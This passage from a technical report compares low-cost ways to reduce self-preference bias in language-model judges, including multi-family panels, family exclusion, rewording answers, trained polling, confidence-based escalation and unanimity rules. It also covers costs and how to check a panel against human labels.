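Outside evidence can also improve the training. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the self-judging Qwen model the correct answer to 10% of the problems, its accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training. With 1%, its accuracy fell only slightly. This is easy to do in school mathematics, because each correct answer is a single number. For essays or résumés, the nearest equivalent would be human judgments, and the experiment does not show how many a developer would need.

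## How should a panel be chosen, and when is another cheap remedy better?

A panel is one of several inexpensive ways to reduce self-preference, and some of the others need no extra judge. The table compares the main ones. Researchers measured bias in different ways and on different tasks, so their figures can't be used to rank the remedies. An empty cell means they did not measure the effect.

| Remedy | What it needs | Effect on self-preference | Effect on accuracy | Tested by |
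|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small co-judges beside a large judge | Two extra calls per comparison | Down 60% to 71% | | Xu and colleagues |
| Majority of five judges from five families | Four extra calls per criterion | Programming: significant fall for four of five members. Instruction-following: no significant change | Instruction-following: the same or higher | Pombal and colleagues |
| Barring judges from rating their own family | Spare judges from other families | No ranking changed, but there was little bias to remove | | Apartsin and Aperstein |
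| Telling the judge to ignore authorship | A sentence in the prompt | Down 17% to 62% | | Xu and colleagues |
| Replacing two words of the judge's own answer | A call to another model, and knowing which answer is the judge's | In four judges, 3 to 7 points fewer verdicts for their own wrong answers | From −2.8% to +5.4% across nine judges | Mahbub and Feng |
| Yes/no criteria instead of pairwise choice | Written criteria for each task | Lower than with pairwise choice | Judges put 75% to 86% of pairs in the right order | Pombal and colleagues |
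| Five separate choices per pair | A longer prompt and reply | Down 31.5% on average | Little change on clear-cut pairs | Yang and colleagues |
| Dropping criteria on which judges disagree | Several judges' verdicts on every criterion | Down | | Pombal and colleagues |

### Changing the question

An instruction to ignore authorship costs almost nothing, but in the résumé study it worked well for only one judge in three. A similar instruction can do harm. In *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked three small judges to review their first verdicts and correct any bias. They counted how often each judge chose its own wrong answer over another model's correct one on three sets of factual questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 3–7% to 38–41%. For Qwen 2.5 7B it hardly changed, but the model's accuracy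 on other benchmarks fell by about 5 points. Larger judges may handle such instructions better, but an operator should test the wording before relying on it.

Moving away from pairwise choice looks more promising. Pombal and colleagues had nine open-weight judges assess the same IFEval answers in three ways: comparing two answers, estimating what share of the criteria an answer met, and deciding which criteria it met. Self-preference was clearly strongest in the pairwise format. The judges saw the criteria in every format, so the other two probably did better because they didn't show two answers side by side, where a judge may more easily pick out its own.

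The choice of criteria also affects self-preference. On HealthBench, judges favoured their own answers more on negative criteria, which deduct points, and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals. They did so less on criteria about accuracy.

Operators who need pairwise verdicts can have the judge compare the answers on each criterion separately. Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose between two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices as the verdict. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% across four models with strong self-preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 70%, so the other three must have improved much less on average.

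A reference answer should help when a judge prefers its own answer because it has made a mistake, since the judge can then check against something besides its own belief. A judge can still ignore the reference, as GPT-4 apparently did in the first jury experiment. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 agreed with 69% of the labels on summaries when it had the source document, but with only 56% on general answers when it had no reference. The texts also differed, and the comparison does not directly measure self-preference.

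Dropping disputed criteria requires several judges' verdicts on every criterion, and an operator who has those could just as easily take a vote. Dropping criteria makes more sense for a benchmark that many people will reuse, because the developers can run the panel once to find the disputed criteria and everyone else can then use a single judge.

### Barring judges from their own family

It is safer to exclude all judges from the same family as the model being evaluated, not just the model itself, because related models may also favour its work. Pombal and colleagues found that, on LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed failed answers from GPT-oss-120B, a model from the same family, about 12 times as often as failed answers from unrelated models.

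Excluding judges from a candidate's own family can create a new unfairness, because different candidates then face different judges. Suppose a panel takes the mean score, and judge A gives every text 6 points more than judges B and C do. A candidate from A's family is scored only by B and C and gets no bonus, while a candidate from B's family is scored by A and C and gets a 3-point bonus. The operator can correct this by measuring each judge's general leniency on texts that all the judges scored, then subtracting it from that judge's scores before taking the mean.

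In a pairwise comparison, the operator should exclude judges from the same model family as either candidate. If the candidates come from two different families on the panel, a panel of five judges from different families still has three eligible judges, but a panel of three has only one.

Sometimes one judge is enough. For example, a company comparing GPT-5's answers with those of its own staff can remove self-preference by using a capable judge from another developer. That judge may still prefer machine-written text, or favour GPT-5 if the judge was trained on a GPT model's output.

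### Hiding who wrote the text

If judges favour text they recognise, disguising it should make them fairer. Mahbub and Feng tested this on the multiple-choice answers described earlier, each made up of one of four options and a short reason. They counted only verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

To disguise the judge's answer, a separate model (Llama 3.3 70B) replaced two words of the reason with synonyms. Besides the five original judges, Mahbub and Feng tried four more, with these results:

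| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong | After the change | Recognised its own answer | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

All four judges improved, but three still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mistral improved most even though it had rarely recognised its own answers, so recognition may not be the whole explanation.

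To check whether the new words had made the answers worse, the researchers showed the same altered answers to judges that had written neither text. Those judges changed their preferences much less. The researchers also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the change, with five people per answer, and found no detectable difference in quality.

A disguise could also make a judge reject its own correct answers. When Mahbub and Feng included those cases, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three. Accuracy fell most, by 2.8%, for DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the original five judges.

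As noted earlier, self-preference got worse when the judge rewrote the rival's answer to remove all difference in style. The two answers still gave different options, and a judge that misreads the passage and picks B will prefer the text that argues for B, whoever wrote it.

Mahbub and Feng swapped the reasons to separate the effects of style and belief. The judge saw its own option with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more willing to choose the rival's correct option when their own words supported it. The two weaker judges were swayed more by the rival's reasoning, even though it now supported their own wrong option. Both style and belief can therefore affect a verdict.

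Rewording an answer can hide its style, but it can't hide the beliefs the answer expresses without changing what the answer says. A judge must also rely on its own beliefs about what is correct to be useful. When one judge misreads the passage, a panel has an advantage over rewording because another judge may have read it correctly. That advantage disappears if the judges share the misreading.

Disguising which model wrote an answer may work better for code, where the same program can be written in many ways. Mahbub and Feng restyled programs written by two Llama models and kept only the versions that produced the same output as the originals. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, restyling raised its share of correct verdicts from 23% to 55%. Restyling did not improve Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts when it compared its programs with GPT-4o's. The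 samples for each pair of models seem to have been small.

### Training judges on one another's answers

Liu and colleagues changed the judges themselves, by a method that they call group-based polling. Despite the name, the judges do not vote on one another's verdicts. Three models each write five answers to a question, and a separate program converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An answer *y* then gets a score for how closely it resembles the other models' answers:

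score(*y*) = average of cos(E(*y*), E(*a*ⱼ)) over the other models *j*

Here E(*y*) is the list of numbers for *y*, *a*ⱼ is model *j*'s answer, and cos measures similarity, with a maximum of 1. For each of 7,992 questions, the researchers took the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trained all three models to prefer the higher-scoring one, using no human labels.

On average, Qwen 2.5 7B went from choosing its own wrong answer over a correct one 65.5% of the time to 50.6%. Its average accuracy on five other benchmarks rose by about 3 points, to 66.7%. Gemma 2 9B also became fairer and more accurate. Llama 3.1 8B had little bias to begin with, and its average accuracy hardly changed.

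It is less clear that polling caused the improvement. When Liu and colleagues trained on randomly chosen pairs of answers instead, Qwen's rate still fell to about 54%, most of the drop seen with polling. Gemma's rate rose, so polling seems to have helped Gemma. A group of three Qwen models reduced the 7B model's rate further than the mixed group did, to 35%, but with a smaller gain in accuracy.

The method needs access to the models' weights, so it cannot be used with judges rented from a developer. Liu and colleagues report that it took 13.3 hours of GPU time, compared with 1.3 hours for the untrained Qwen judge. Each trained judge then works alone and needs only the usual amount of computation per verdict, so the training could be worthwhile for someone who uses small judges heavily. Liu and colleagues did not test models with more than 14 billion parameters or compare the method with a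 simple vote. Because the training rewards agreement, it may also spread mistakes from one model to another, which would make them a worse panel.

### What 10,000 comparisons cost

Li and colleagues measured what current judges cost on a common set of 120 judgments, using the prices in force when they ran the test. Two thirds of the judgments were pairwise comparisons. The judges replied with a verdict and probabilities but no explanation, and most reasoning models ran at low effort. Developers do not publish the size of most of these models, so price stands in for size here:

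| Judges | 10,000 comparisons | In both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone | $122 | $244 |
| GPT-6 Astra with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3 Flash | $131 | $262 |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | $157 | $315 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-oss-120B | $11–$13 | $22–$27 |

Adding two cheap co-judges to the large judge raises the cost by only about 7%, while three mid-priced judges cost more than the large one alone. The 2024 jury was seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo. Among these models, only a panel of cheap judges saves that much, but cheap judges have trouble with hard questions. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with objectively correct answers, the three cheap judges in the last row were right 64% to 76% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-6 Astra.

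Changing the main judge can save more than changing the panel. GPT-5.6 Sol would cost $61 for the same work, and it was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra over 4,850 judgments. Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost $50, so it is a cheap way to compare OpenAI models without an OpenAI judge.

### Calling the panel only when the first judge is unsure

A panel costs less if it votes only on the difficult cases. Li and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which a cheap judge passes uncertain cases to one stronger judge. The cheap judge was JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict, writes no text, and costs about 44 cents per 10,000 judgments.

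JEV's confidence was a good guide to when another judge would help. On the 3,744 items where JEV gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.9, it was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.4%. On the other 1,106, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 75.0%.

The researchers then fixed a threshold and applied it to 1,610 new pairs. JEV passed 31% of them to GPT-6 Astra, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost. On 570 harder pairs from two other sources, JEV passed 74% to GPT-6 Astra. The combination had the same accuracy as GPT-6 Astra alone and cost about a quarter less.

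At the 31% rate, calling the mid-priced panel only for uncertain cases would cost roughly $50 to $65 instead of $157. But no one has shown that the method would remain as accurate with a panel as the second stage, or with an ordinary small model as the first. Of the eight inexpensive or open-weight first judges that Li and colleagues tried, only JEV stayed within two points of GPT-6 Astra on both main benchmarks while saving at least 30% on each. Even JEV matched the labels only 53.5% of the time on general answers with no reference, although its average confidence was 0.91.

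Self-preference is a particular problem for this arrangement, because a judge that confidently prefers its own text will never trigger the panel. JEV avoids this only because it has no text of its own to favour. If the first judge is an ordinary language model, the operator should also call the panel whenever a model from that judge's family wrote one of the texts.

### Requiring unanimity

For some tasks, a false approval does much more harm than a false rejection. A faulty database query can run without an error message and return the wrong sales figures, while a rejected query only goes to a person for review. In such cases, evaluators can require every judge to approve an answer before it is accepted.

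Suppose three judges make independent errors, and each approves 95% of correct queries and 30% of wrong ones. A majority vote approves 99% of correct queries and 22% of wrong ones. A unanimous vote approves 86% of correct queries but only 3% of wrong ones. Shared errors would weaken this protection against approving wrong queries.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested the rule on 492 queries that six open models wrote for an online shop's database. A query counted as correct if it gave the same results as a human-written one on ten versions of the database. The same six models served as judges, in every possible panel of one to six.

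Some single judges approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of two or three that had to approve unanimously did slightly better, and the best still approved nearly all the correct queries. Most panels of four or five had low rates of false approval, but panels of this size also rejected more correct queries. The choice of models mattered as well as the number. The rates of false approval are probably imprecise because the models wrote few wrong queries. Ullah and Serwadda did not compare unanimity with a majority vote.

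Unanimity also limits self-preference, because a judge can't approve its own faulty answer alone. But it gives every judge a veto, which a biased judge could use to reject other models' answers. Unanimity therefore works better for approving answers than for ranking candidates.

### Weak co-judges or accurate ones?

Weak co-judges dilute the main judge's bias but also overrule some of its correct verdicts. More accurate co-judges overrule fewer, but they may share the main judge's mistakes. Judging by the accuracy figures from Li and colleagues, much depends on the task. If the judges' errors were independent, adding GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-6 Astra would raise accuracy from 92.5% to about 98% on the ordinary comparisons of RewardBench, but lower it from 93% to about 88% on JudgeBench.

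It helps to count the verdicts that the co-judges change. Suppose that the main judge is right on 85 of 100 comparisons:

| Co-judges | Mistakes corrected | Correct verdicts overturned | Panel is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right on 65, with independent errors | 6 | 10 | 81 |
| Each right on 85, with shared errors | 6 | 1 | 90 |

In the second row, each co-judge repeats seven of the main judge's 15 mistakes, an error correlation of about 0.37. The accurate pair corrects no more mistakes than the weak pair, but it introduces far fewer new ones. An operator should therefore screen judges for accuracy first, then choose those that make different mistakes from among the judges that pass.

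Choosing judges for accuracy alone is not enough, since panels of more accurate judges had members with more self-preference in the composition regression. But Yang and colleagues found three judges that are both able and fair: an early-2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast and Kimi Linear. The operator still has to check how they treat the main judge's answers.

The operator should test each candidate judge's ability with the prompt that the panel will use. In the same experiment, which asked judges to answer with a single letter, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking were right on only 55% and 51% of the clear-cut pairs. Once the candidates have passed, replacing one with a judge that makes different mistakes may help, as it did slightly in the 32-judge study.

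### A check on a small labelled sample

An operator can test a panel by comparing its choices with human labels on a few hundred pairs of texts from the real task. People mark the better text in each pair without knowing who wrote it, and every judge evaluates each pair in both orders.

**Bias by family.** Take the comparisons in which exactly one text comes from family *f*, and count a tie as half a win:

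bias(*f*) = share that the panel awards to *f* − share that people award to *f*

If the panel prefers Gemini models in 58% of these comparisons and people prefer them in 50%, the panel's bias is 8 points. With 100 comparisons, and a panel that disagrees with people on 20 of them, the margin of error is about plus or minus 9 points. A sample that size can detect a bias like the 30 points that remained in the résumé experiment, but not a two-point advantage on a leaderboard. Repeating the calculation for each judge shows whether voting reduced the bias. If the sample includes human writers and every judge underrates them, another model is unlikely to fix the problem.

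To test whether a panel is more accurate than the best single judge, the operator can count the comparisons that only the panel gets right and those that only the judge gets right. If the counts are 24 and 15 out of 300, the panel leads by 3 points with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the operator can't yet say which is better. The top judge's score on any sample is partly luck, so the operator should pick the judge using half of the labels and compare it with the panel on the other half.

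**Error correlation.** For each pair of judges, let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the shares of comparisons that each gets wrong, and *w*₁₂ the share that both get wrong:

*r* = (*w*₁₂ − *w*₁ × *w*₂) / √(*w*₁ × (1 − *w*₁) × *w*₂ × (1 − *w*₂))

If two judges are each wrong on 20% of comparisons and both wrong on 10%, the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.375. Three judges with that average correlation have about 1.7 effective votes. A fourth judge with similar errors would raise that only to about 1.9.

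The results apply only to the judge versions that the operator tested. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 differed by 20 points in self-preference, so the operator should repeat the check whenever a developer updates one of the models.
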